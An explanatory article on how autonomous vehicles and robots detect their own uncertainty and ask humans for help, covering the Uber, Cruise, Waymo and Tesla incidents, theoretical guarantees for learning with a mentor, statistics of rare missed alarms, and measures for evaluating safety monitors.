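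With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her, treating her as stationary. It then recognised a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped that plan. Uber's developers had disabled emergency steering and braking because these had behaved erratically, so the car began to slow only gently. It alerted the safety driver about 0.2 seconds before the impact. Fortune (2019) reports that the driver had been watching a video, and that Uber had cut safety drivers from two per car to one less than five months earlier.

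The changing labels were a sign that the classifier was uncertain, although these accounts don't include the probabilities behind them. They appeared early enough, but the software didn't slow the car in response. The car could have slowed down without identifying her, since it had to avoid her in any case. The fallbacks also failed, because the developers had turned off hard braking and the safety driver wasn't watching the road. Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

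### A car that stopped and then moved again

A driverless car operated by Cruise made the opposite mistake in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres.

According to the technical review that Cruise commissioned, the software mistook the collision for a side impact. It was programmed to respond to a side impact by moving the car out of traffic, and in its recall notice for 950 cars, Cruise explained that the software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. The signal in this case was a collision detector's output, not a classifier's uncertainty about an object, and the response failed because it relied on that output.

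Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, as the deaths of the two Tesla drivers suggest. After this collision, pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software had not established that. An uncertainty alarm would have made no difference if it had triggered the same manoeuvre. In Sinha and colleagues' terms, the fallback depended on information that was no longer reliable.

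### When every car asks at once

A robot that can ask a person for help doesn't need a programmed response for every situation, but the person must have time to answer. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car asks for help once an hour and each answer takes two minutes, the requests keep about 33 operators busy. If each car asks five times an hour, they keep about 167 busy.

Suppose the company has 40 operators, about 20% more than it needs on an ordinary day. One morning, conditions change and every car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. The operators can give only 20 answers a minute, which keeps about 200 cars moving. Another 40 are getting an answer, and the remaining 760 are standing still, waiting an average of 38 minutes for an operator.

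A small reserve of operators is enough when cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons. But cars that run the same software tend to become uncertain about the same things, so a change that affects a whole city can make them all need help at once.

Something like this happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion.

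San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes the consequences more fully in its report of a public hearing in March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and in at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. The surge in requests also delayed answers on the telephone line that emergency crews use to reach the company.

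The cars' caution worked as designed, and they crossed thousands of dark signals, which shows that they could often manage without help. The failure came when cars had to wait for an answer in places where waiting was unsafe for others. Waymo hasn't explained what triggers a request for help. It could be a classifier's uncertainty, but it could also be a rule about dark signals or doubt about what other drivers will do.

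In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith distinguishes a car that pauses in an active lane from one that reaches a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable state in which the car can safely remain. A car that pauses in the lane has no adequate fallback of its own, because it depends on a person to get it out. Smith also noticed that some of the stalled cars were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived might free a car that still had nowhere to go. If the blackout had also cut off the mobile network, no operator could have helped.

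Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests for help, but it also leaves more decisions to the cars. At the hearing, the company declined to say how many remote operators it has per car, so outsiders can't calculate how large a surge in requests it could handle. Proofs that a robot can stay safe by asking a mentor usually assume that the mentor always answers.

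### Warnings that came too late

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on the driver as its fallback. The driver has to supervise it at all times, and the car is supposed to warn them when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras. Tesla introduced this "degradation detection" when it began removing radar from its cars in 2021.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility in October 2024. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes this as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents to examine. In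 the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system either failed to detect that the cameras were impaired or gave no warning until just before impact.

Gurău and colleagues put the time a person needs to take control at up to 15 seconds, so such a warning is of little use. A driver who is already watching the road can react much faster, but NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) suggests that the drivers may not have known that the system was impaired or that they needed to intervene.

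This signal measures how well the cameras can see, which is related to a classifier's uncertainty but not the same. In principle it could help where an object's uncertainty score can't, because a vehicle that the software hasn't detected gets no score. In the crashes that NHTSA describes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In some cases the system raised no alarm, and in others the alarm left too little time to respond.

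Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The company concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all the crashes consistently, so the true number may be higher.

In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the confidence threshold that triggers each warning, the time between detecting poor visibility and alerting the driver, and the numbers of false and missed alarms. It asked what Tesla had done to reduce needless braking and whether those changes had affected the number of missed alarms. It also asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency gave Tesla until 12 August to answer.

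## Can asking for help be proved to keep a robot safe over a long life?

An experiment can show how well asking for help works only while the experiment lasts. Several theorists have tried to prove that it could work for a robot's whole life. In their models, a learning program receives a series of inputs. For each one, it can respond by itself or say "I don't know" and learn the right response. The theorists have to prove that the program does little harm and that its questions become rare, since a robot that asks about everything isn't working alone.

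### Never wrong, but allowed not to know

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a strict version of this problem. The learner starts with a set of candidate rules, one of which is true. Inputs can arrive in any order, including the worst possible one. Every answer the learner gives must be accurate to within a stated margin, and a single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure. The probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The total number of "don't know" replies is also limited, however long the run lasts.

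The simplest learner of this kind keeps every candidate that fits what it has seen. If the candidates all give the same answer, it gives that answer. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", receives the correct answer and drops the candidates that were wrong. Each question removes at least one candidate, so a learner that starts with N candidates asks at most N − 1 questions.

In one example, one regular at a bar starts fights and another prevents them by being there. The owner doesn't know who they are but wants to predict whether tonight's group will fight. Ten regulars can form 1,024 groups, but there are only 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker. The owner therefore says "I don't know" on at most 89 evenings and is never wrong.

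But suppose the bar has two troublemakers, Ann and Bob. A fight breaks out on an evening when Ann is the only regular there, so the owner keeps only the candidates in which she is the troublemaker. When Bob is the only regular there, all the remaining candidates predict a quiet evening, and the owner is confidently wrong. The guarantee fails because the true rule was never among the candidates, just as a classifier trained only on cats and dogs cannot label a horse correctly.

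Li, Littman and Walsh acknowledge that answers need not be accurate in this case, and leave it as an open problem. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011), Szita and Szepesvári allowed the best candidate to be somewhat wrong and found that learning could then be substantially slower, even for simple problems.

Never making a mistake can also take a huge number of questions. Suppose a robot is learning a rule such as "go only if these particular features are all present", based on n yes-or-no features. If it is allowed to guess, it makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but if it must never be wrong, it may need a number of questions that grows as 2^(n/2). For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million questions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) analyses compromises between these extremes.

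### An agent that assumes the worst

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that assigns a probability to each of its models of the whole world. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to at least β, then chooses the plan that does best if the worst of these models is true. It hands the decision to a mentor if the mentor might do much better, or if every plan could end with no reward at all. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of handing over falls to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even if nobody has thought to describe that event. The probability that it will is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the initial weight of a model that matches the true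 world except that all reward stops once the event happens. If w is one in a million, keeping this limit to 1% requires 1 − β to be no more than one in 100 million. The true world must again be among the models, and the calculation is intractable unless the models are very simple. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves similar results for an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when acting by itself looks risky, but it too leaves a computable version for later work.

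### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) dropped the models of the world in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* and focused on irreparable harm, which they call catastrophe. At each step t, the robot receives an input x and takes an action y. Let μ(x, y) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is the product of these probabilities.

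Small risks add up over a long life, so the robot has to keep their total low. Most work in learning theory tries to show only that the average loss per step falls to zero, which is a weaker guarantee. A program that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps does well by that standard, but that is too many if each mistake could kill someone.

The robot can ask a mentor, such as a human operator, who has a fixed policy and so always takes the same action for the same input. When asked, the mentor shows the right action for the current input and the robot takes it. The robot gets no other feedback, because nobody can observe the probability of an accident that didn't happen. Plaut and colleagues measure the robot's added risk as

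(product of the mentor's μ) − (product of the robot's μ)

and they want both this total and the share of steps with questions to approach zero as T grows.

To learn anything from an answer, the robot has to apply it to other inputs. The proof therefore assumes what they call local generalisation. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any other input x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

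The left side is the change in the survival chance if the robot uses the answer for x′ when it is facing x. If the mentor brakes for a pedestrian 10 metres ahead, braking should also be nearly right for one 10.5 metres ahead. The constant L sets how quickly the survival chance can change as the distance between x and x′ grows.

### A world where rare questions are fatal

Even with local generalisation and a perfectly safe mentor, a robot that asks for help less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues proved this for every way of choosing when to ask, by constructing a world in which the robot's chance of survival tends to zero while the mentor's stays at 1.

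In this world, each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The range is divided into f equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is safe there. The safe action has a survival chance of 1. The other action's survival chance is also 1 at the edges of the section, but falls in a straight line to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, the lowest value possible under local generalisation. Since both actions are equally safe at the edges, an answer about one section gives no information about the next.

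Suppose the robot takes a million steps and asks 100 questions, and L = 1. The proof sets the number of sections, f, to about √(questions × steps), which is 10,000. The questions cover at most 100 sections, so in the other 9,900 the robot can only guess, and it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and the robot takes about 495,000 of them, which reduces its chance of survival to about e^(−12.4), or four in a million.

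The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of steps. With fewer sections than questions, the robot could ask about every section. With as many sections as steps, the dips would be so shallow that even a robot that was wrong every time would have about a 78% chance of surviving.

Few real mentors behave like this, because the right action here follows no pattern. The theorem is about the worst world for each length of life, so asking rarely may still be safe when the mentor's behaviour is simpler.

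### Asking when an input is far from anything known

Plaut and colleagues therefore limited how complicated the mentor's policy can be by assuming that it belongs to a known set of policies with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of inputs on which policies in the set can produce every possible combination of actions. For example, policies of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres" have a VC dimension of 1. We can choose c to give either action for a single obstacle, but no value of c makes the car brake for the farther of two obstacles and not for the nearer. The world with 10,000 coin tosses needs a set with a VC dimension of 10,000, and the required dimension keeps growing with T.

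They also assume that the inputs are spread out, so that no region receives more than 1/σ times its share under a uniform distribution, for some fixed σ. This second condition is unnecessary if the policies have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity.

Let n be the number of dimensions of the input and s the distance within which an input counts as familiar. At each step, the algorithm works as follows:

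1. It picks a policy at random from a list of candidates, favouring those that have agreed with the mentor so far.
2. With a fixed probability p, it asks the mentor whatever the input is, and reduces the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
3. It takes the action proposed by the chosen policy and searches its stored answers for inputs where the mentor took that same action. If none lies within s of the current input, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.
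4. Otherwise, it carries out the proposed action.

The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. If the mentor took the proposed action for an input within distance s of the current one, local generalisation ensures that the action adds a risk of at most L × s, even if it is wrong. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the robot makes about T × sⁿ mistakes, so the total added risk is at most about T × sⁿ⁺¹. A smaller s makes the robot safer but means it asks more questions.

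With s = T^(−2/(2n+1)), the limits on added risk and on the number of questions become

added risk: T^(−1/(2n+1))
questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

The added risk and the share of steps on which the robot asks for help both go to zero as T grows. Plaut and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first known to guarantee this without the Bayesian calculations that make agents like Cohen and Hutter's impractical.

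### What the limits allow in a million steps

Both limits approach zero very slowly. The table shows them for a million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Input dimensions | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 720,000 |

When inputs have ten dimensions, the robot asks for help with nearly three quarters of them, and the proof still can't rule out a 50% chance of an avoidable catastrophe. Points in a ten-dimensional space are so far apart that the robot has to treat quite distant inputs as familiar to avoid asking about nearly everything.

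These upper limits hold even for the worst world that satisfies the assumptions, so a robot in an ordinary building might run a far smaller risk. But the omitted factors, which include L, the VC dimension and log T, can make the limits much weaker than they appear in the table.

The number of questions is closer to a prediction, because the robot asks most of them at random. With two dimensions and these settings, p is about 0.25, so the robot asks at random on about a quarter of its steps, even if nothing unfamiliar ever happens. Engineers could lower p, but the proof would then allow more mistakes.

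A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes a million steps in 28 hours. With two dimensions, reducing the limit on added risk to 1% takes 10 billion steps, or about 32 years of continuous work. In that time the robot would ask a billion questions, an average of one every second. With ten dimensions, reducing the limit to 1% would take 10^42 steps.

The limit on risk is lower for a longer planned life because engineers choose s and p from the planned number of steps. A robot meant to last longer therefore uses a stricter standard for what counts as familiar from its first day, but a robot doesn't become safer by working past the end of its planned life.

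### Actions that change what happens next

The 2024 proof compares the robot with a mentor who faces the same inputs. A robot that had locked itself in a storeroom would do as well as a mentor in the same storeroom, since neither could harm anyone there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by starting the robot and the mentor in the same state, letting them act separately, and comparing the rewards they collect. A robot that shuts itself away now loses all the reward it could have earned outside.

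The proof has three stages. The first turns any ordinary learning method into one that asks at random and learns only from those answers. The second adds the distance check, which avoids catastrophe. The third shows that a method guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every world that fits the assumptions must also collect nearly as much reward as the mentor, because a robot that rarely strays from the situations the mentor would reach can't fall far behind. If the reward for each step is between 0 and 1, the robot's shortfall is at most T + 1 times the limit on its added risk. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed a finite number of situations, so a robot with enough time could ask about every one.

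The new settings reduce the number of questions but raise the limit on risk. With two dimensions and a million steps, the robot asks about 100,000 questions and the added risk is at most about 0.1, so it may lose up to 10% of the possible reward. With ten dimensions, the figures are 534,000 questions and 0.53. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting the robot with recorded examples so that it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

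### A distance that reflects danger

The robot needs a measure of distance that puts two inputs close together only if the same action is about equally safe for both. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a measure based on width alone would not meet this requirement, and a suitable measure would have to put the two spots far apart.

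The robot doesn't have to know L or understand how the measure works, as long as it can find the distance to the nearest stored input. In principle, engineers could use an unfamiliar-input detector to find this distance, but the detector would have to be perfect. After feature collapse, for example, a robot could calculate a distance of zero between a horse-drawn carriage and a van, and so never ask for help.

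Adding features might separate the carriage from the van, but each feature adds a dimension. With 100 dimensions and a million steps, the formulas in the 2024 paper give about 970,000 questions and a limit of 0.93 on added risk, which is too high to guarantee much. The proof is therefore most useful for a robot whose dangers depend on two or three measurements, such as its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle.

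Video also causes difficulty for the proof that covers policies with a finite VC dimension. That proof needs inputs that are spread out, but each camera image is almost identical to the one before, so the next input nearly always falls in a tiny region. The limits it proves grow in proportion to 1/σ, and σ would be very small here. The alternative condition, a finite Littlestone dimension, is hard to meet, since even the simple rule "brake if closer than c metres" fails it if c can be any number in a range.

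The set of policies must also contain the mentor's policy, an assumption of the same kind that failed in the bar with two troublemakers. A larger set is more likely to contain it but takes more computation. For two input dimensions and a million steps, the 2024 proof uses a list of up to 2.6 million candidates if the VC dimension is 1, and up to about 10^64 if it is 10. The algorithm has to update the candidates' weights whenever it asks a random question.

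### A mentor who always answers

In these models, time stops while the mentor answers, but a real car keeps moving. Operators can also fall behind when many cars ask for help at once, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco blackout. A robot that makes ten decisions a second and asks for help with a quarter of them would need 2.5 answers a second from its mentor.

The mentor also has to be safe. The proofs limit only the risk that the robot adds, so a robot that learns from a mentor with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe may have a total risk of 5% plus the added amount. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for a task, it may be better not to give that task to a robot.

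Later work relaxes the assumption that help is always there. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), the available experts can change from one round to the next, and the program learns which experts are worth asking and how to correct their answers. But the paper's guarantee covers accumulated losses, so it doesn't rule out a single fatal mistake.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, removed the mentor because a human supervisor for every robot may be impractical. At each step, their agent either follows an existing policy, which can gain at most 1 but lose any amount, or does nothing, which always scores 0. It follows the policy only if the input is close enough to familiar ones and past results nearby don't show that acting is harmful. If the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, the average gap per step between its score and that of the best possible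 choices goes to zero.

Liaw and Plaut also proved that some caution is unavoidable. If extreme inputs are common enough, an agent that always acts on its first input can have an infinite expected loss. But if every input is far from familiar ones, no agent can safely find out whether acting would be worthwhile, so its best option is to keep doing nothing. Their result also weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows, and it assumes that doing nothing is safe, which isn't true for a car in the fast lane.

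### A right answer that never changes

The proofs assume that the mentor always takes the same action when the robot senses the same thing. If an operator stops the car because of a siren that the car has no microphone to hear, the car stores "stop" as the answer for an ordinary street. Two operators who would handle the same junction differently also break the assumption, even if both are safe drivers.

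The right answer can change over several years. If the city makes a street one-way and the robot misses the new sign, the street still looks familiar, and the robot follows its stored answers and drives down it as before. The distance check doesn't catch this because it measures how unusual an input is, not how old the stored answers are.

Engineers could include the date in the input, so that old answers gradually become distant from current inputs and the robot has to ask again. This would protect it from outdated advice, but its questions might never become rare.

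## How would anyone show that missed alarms are rare enough?

To turn a miss rate into a number of accidents, we also need to know how often the robot meets danger and how long it works. Suppose a robot meets a dangerous unfamiliar input once every 1,000 hours, and its alarm misses 10% of them. On average, it then makes one unprotected error, meaning a wrong output that it acts on without an alarm, every 10,000 hours. If these errors occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one in T hours is

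1 − e^(−λT)

Over 25,000 hours, or nearly three years of continuous work, λT is 2.5 and the chance of at least one unprotected error is 92%. A fleet that works 5 million hours a year would make about 500 such errors a year.

A 10% miss rate may be optimistic. Image networks with a standard threshold accepted about two thirds of unfamiliar photographs, and at that rate the robot would make an unprotected error every 1,500 hours. But many of these errors may do no harm. If one in 100 injures someone, the fleet would injure about five people a year at the 10% miss rate.

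### Counting encounters instead of images

A camera that takes ten images a second gives the alarm ten chances a second to catch an object. If the alarm had an independent 10% chance of missing the object in each image, the chance of missing it in all ten would be one in 10 billion. But successive images show the object from nearly the same angle and in the same light, so whatever misled the classifier in one image is usually still there in the next.

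*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) shows how much misses can cluster in successive images. It reports tests of a pedestrian detector for emergency braking in a driving simulator. Within 80 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian in about 0.14% of the images that contained one. If the misses were independent, about 0.002% of all runs of five successive images would contain two or more. In the tests, 0.13% did, about 70 times as many.

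Engineers should therefore count encounters rather than images. The final test of this detector used 208,884 images, but they came from fewer than 1,900 scripted scenes with only three different human figures.

### Three million hours without an accident

If a fleet's true accident rate is λ per hour, the chance that it works T hours without an accident is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After T hours without an accident, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

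Showing that accidents happen less than once per million hours takes 3 million hours of operation without an accident. A single robot would need 342 years of continuous work, while a fleet that works 5 million hours a year would need about seven months. If one accident happens, the total rises to 4.7 million hours, and if two happen, to 6.3 million.

Measuring the miss rate separately saves time only if engineers can stage the dangerous encounters. If the robot meets one per 1,000 hours, it can miss at most one in 1,000 encounters to stay within a limit of one unprotected error per million hours. By the same rule, showing this takes 3,000 encounters without a miss, which would again require 3 million hours if the encounters weren't staged. Engineers can stage 3,000 encounters much faster on a test track or in a simulator, but only the kinds they have thought of.

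The calculation also assumes that the robot and its surroundings stay the same. If the company changes the classifier every month, the fleet collects only about 417,000 hours with each version. A month without a missed alarm then shows only that the rate is below about one per 139,000 hours. To count the earlier hours, the company would need a separate argument that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

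### What long deployments have shown

Research robots have worked unattended for days or weeks at a time, which is far too short to measure rare errors. *Sobi* (Stuede, Westermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a service robot that patrolled indoors for 16 days, charging itself between patrols and travelling for an average of 5.5 hours per weekday. Sixteen days include at most 12 weekdays, so it travelled for at most about 66 hours on weekdays. Even if it made no dangerous errors in that time, the rule of three would show only that such errors happen less than once every 22 hours.

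Sobi's monitoring system restores failed components so that the robot can keep working without unplanned help. A missed alarm is a different kind of failure. When a program crashes or a sensor stops sending data, another program can detect the problem and restart it. But a classifier that confidently mislabels a person is still running normally, so there is no failed component to restore.

*The STRANDS Project* (2016) describes mobile robots built for long installations in security and care settings. It notes that indoor spaces are less physically risky than outdoor ones but change more over short and medium periods. For example, a corridor may contain a bed in the morning and a row of chairs in the afternoon. The project aimed for robots to use their long run times to learn about such changes and improve. This learning could reduce errors, but it also makes a robot's earlier hours of operation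 weaker evidence of how it will behave next.

### When the threshold no longer fits

Over several years, a robot will meet new seasons and new objects, its lenses will wear, and engineers will update its software. Agia lists open-ended variability and shifts in the inputs among the problems that learned robot controllers face once they are in use. Any of these changes can move the uncertainty scores while the alarm threshold stays the same.

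For example, suppose the scores for familiar and dangerous inputs follow bell curves with the same spread, but the mean for dangerous inputs is three standard deviations higher. Engineers set the threshold so that 5% of familiar inputs raise an alarm. Later, all the scores shift by one standard deviation.

| Scores | Familiar inputs that raise an alarm | Dangerous inputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 5% | 9% |
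| All higher | 26% | 1% |
| All lower | 0.4% | 36% |

If a dirty lens raised the uncertainty scores, the operators would soon notice the needless alarms. But if an update lowered the scores, the robot would ask for help less often, and the operators might mistake this for an improvement.

An update can have this effect even when it makes the classifier more accurate. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues tested classifiers that reject any output with a confidence below 0.8. On one set of network traffic, a simple classifier called logistic regression was wrong 24.5% of the time. The threshold rejected 62% of its outputs, and errors on 1.7% of all inputs got through. A random forest was wrong half as often, but it was so confident that the same threshold rejected 0.1% of its outputs, and errors on 12.3% of all inputs got through. Replacing the first classifier with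 the second and keeping the threshold would have halved the classifier's errors but let about seven times as many through.

In a 2025 journal article also called *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues describe the same problem with hardware. A watchdog timer rejects an output if the classifier takes an unusual amount of time to produce it. A faster processor changes the usual time, so engineers have to set the timer again. They also warn that researchers have tested most confidence measures only on data like the training data, so nobody knows when these measures become overconfident on other inputs.

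Sensor faults can affect monitors in opposite ways. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They added one monitor that checked basic image properties, such as brightness, and another that checked the detector's internal features. They set both monitors using clean images, then degraded the test images.

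In the thickest fog, the detector made errors on 29% of the images, up from 20% without fog, but the first monitor rejected 95% of them. With the strongest noise, as from a failing camera, the detector made errors on 82% of the images. The first monitor rejected every image. The second caught only 6% of the errors, down from 20% on clean images, so it worked worst when errors were most common.

### Errors that nobody records

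Recalibrating the threshold requires knowing which alarms the robot missed, but a missed alarm looks like normal operation in the robot's log unless the robot hit something. Even crashes can be hard to count. For example, Tesla's list of its poor-visibility crashes was incomplete.

People can find common errors by checking a random sample of images, but this doesn't work for rare ones. A camera that takes 10 images a second takes 360 million in 10,000 hours. If an unprotected error happens once in those 10,000 hours and lasts two seconds, it appears in only 20 of those images. A person would have to check about 18 million images, on average, to find one that shows the error.

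A second sensor can find more of these errors, and comparing it with the alarm also gives an estimate of how many both have missed. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals, and Borg and colleagues applied it to reviewers' lists of faults in a requirements document. If the first check finds n₁ cases, the second finds n₂ and m cases are on both lists, the estimated total is

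n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the alarm catches 90 dangerous encounters in a year and a laser scanner catches 50, including 40 that the alarm also caught. The estimated total is about 112, so the alarm missed about 22. The scanner caught 10 of those, and both missed the other 12 or so.

The estimate assumes that the two checks fail independently. If bright sun affects both, they will tend to miss the same encounters, and the true number will be higher than the estimate. Comparing the classifiers in a group can't expose errors that they all make on the same input, so Khokhar and colleagues treat these errors as one of the most critical failures to avoid.

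### Judging a monitor by what happens to the robot

Standard detection scores, such as AUROC, measure how well a monitor sorts inputs, but not how much safer or less useful the robot becomes. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that do:

- Safety gain is the amount of danger that the monitor removes.
- Residual hazard is the amount of danger that remains despite the monitor.
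- Availability cost is the amount of useful work that the robot loses because of the monitor.

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the danger without the monitor. The simplest way to measure them is to count the classifier's outputs. An error that the monitor catches adds to the safety gain, an error that it misses adds to the residual hazard, and a correct output that it rejects adds to the availability cost. Engineers can instead count accidents and lost driving time, which can give very different results.

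Guerin and colleagues showed this with a simulated car that brakes when it detects a pedestrian in its path. A monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible. In 53 runs with various image faults, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. In a second test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and the monitor checked each candidate site in a sharper image.

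| Test | What the researchers counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car | Accidents and lost driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone | Unsafe landing places accepted | 0.805 | 0.195 | not measured |
| Drone | Danger of the place chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | not measured |

The car's monitor caught about three quarters of the detection errors and rarely rejected a correct output. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. Each run ended at the first alarm, so a false alarm near the start eliminated all the driving that would have followed. That overstates the lost time for a car that could continue after a check. The researchers also assumed that the car could stop instantly, which makes the monitor look safer than it would be on a road. Only about eight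 of the 53 runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor, so the share of accidents prevented is uncertain.

The drone's monitor rejected 80% of the unsafe landing places but removed only a third of the danger. If the monitor rejected every candidate landing place, the drone opened a parachute and came down wherever it was, so rejecting a safe place by mistake could put the drone on a road. In some cases the drone would have been safer without the monitor.

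Dario and colleagues applied the output-counting version of the same measures to their runway detector. They combined the two monitors described above with a third, which checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits for a normal landing. On the clean test images, the three together reduced the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, with an availability cost of 0.311, which the researchers consider too high for safety-critical use.

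The safety gain is also less impressive than it looks. The monitors rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting the same number at random would have reduced the residual hazard to 0.120. About 18% of the images they accepted still contained an error, compared with 20% with no monitor. If an aircraft acted on every accepted image, each decision would be only slightly more reliable than without a monitor.

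Engineers can avoid being misled in this way by dividing the residual error by the share of outputs that the classifier accepts. Zoppi and colleagues define the residual error as the share of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong and doesn't reject. On the network traffic, their strictest combination of checks reduced the random forest's error from 12.3% to 2.3% by rejecting 24.5% of the outputs. The error rate among the accepted outputs was 3.0%, a real improvement, although 59% of the rejected outputs had been correct.

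Their best result was on sensor data from metro trains, where they checked the inputs with a classifier that separated familiar from unknown ones. The check reduced the error from 12.6% to 0.13%, and more than 99% of the outputs it rejected were wrong. Training such a classifier normally requires examples of both kinds of input.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies Guerin and colleagues' three measures to a monitor of a car's perception. It also includes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

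### A safety case with an unfamiliar-input detector

The pedestrian detector that Borg and colleagues tested belongs to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that they built and published with its full safety case. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and they insist that nobody should use it in a real car. They deliberately limited its intended use to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the method they followed required 34 pieces of evidence.

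When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network finds one, an autoencoder like the one in Richter and Roy's robot checks whether the image resembles the training data. The car brakes only if the image passes this check. An alarm from the autoencoder therefore prevents braking, the opposite of what an alarm does in most of the robots discussed so far.

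The reason is that a driver is present and can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian. But the driver can't prevent SMIRK from braking hard for nothing, and the car behind may then hit them. The researchers therefore used the autoencoder to reduce false detections. The table compares the requirements with the results of the final test, which engineers from a separate company led.

| Requirement | Limit | Without autoencoder | With autoencoder |
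|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the autoencoder, the system failed the limit on false detections. With it, the system met all four limits in the table, but it missed nearly 18 times as many pedestrians at close range.

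The autoencoder caused 2,762 of these extra misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of the same male road worker. The training data contained no road workers, so the autoencoder was probably correct to flag him as unfamiliar, but the network had correctly recognised him as a pedestrian. SMIRK keeps treating an object as an anomaly once the autoencoder has rejected it, so a single rejection could stop the car from braking for him at all.

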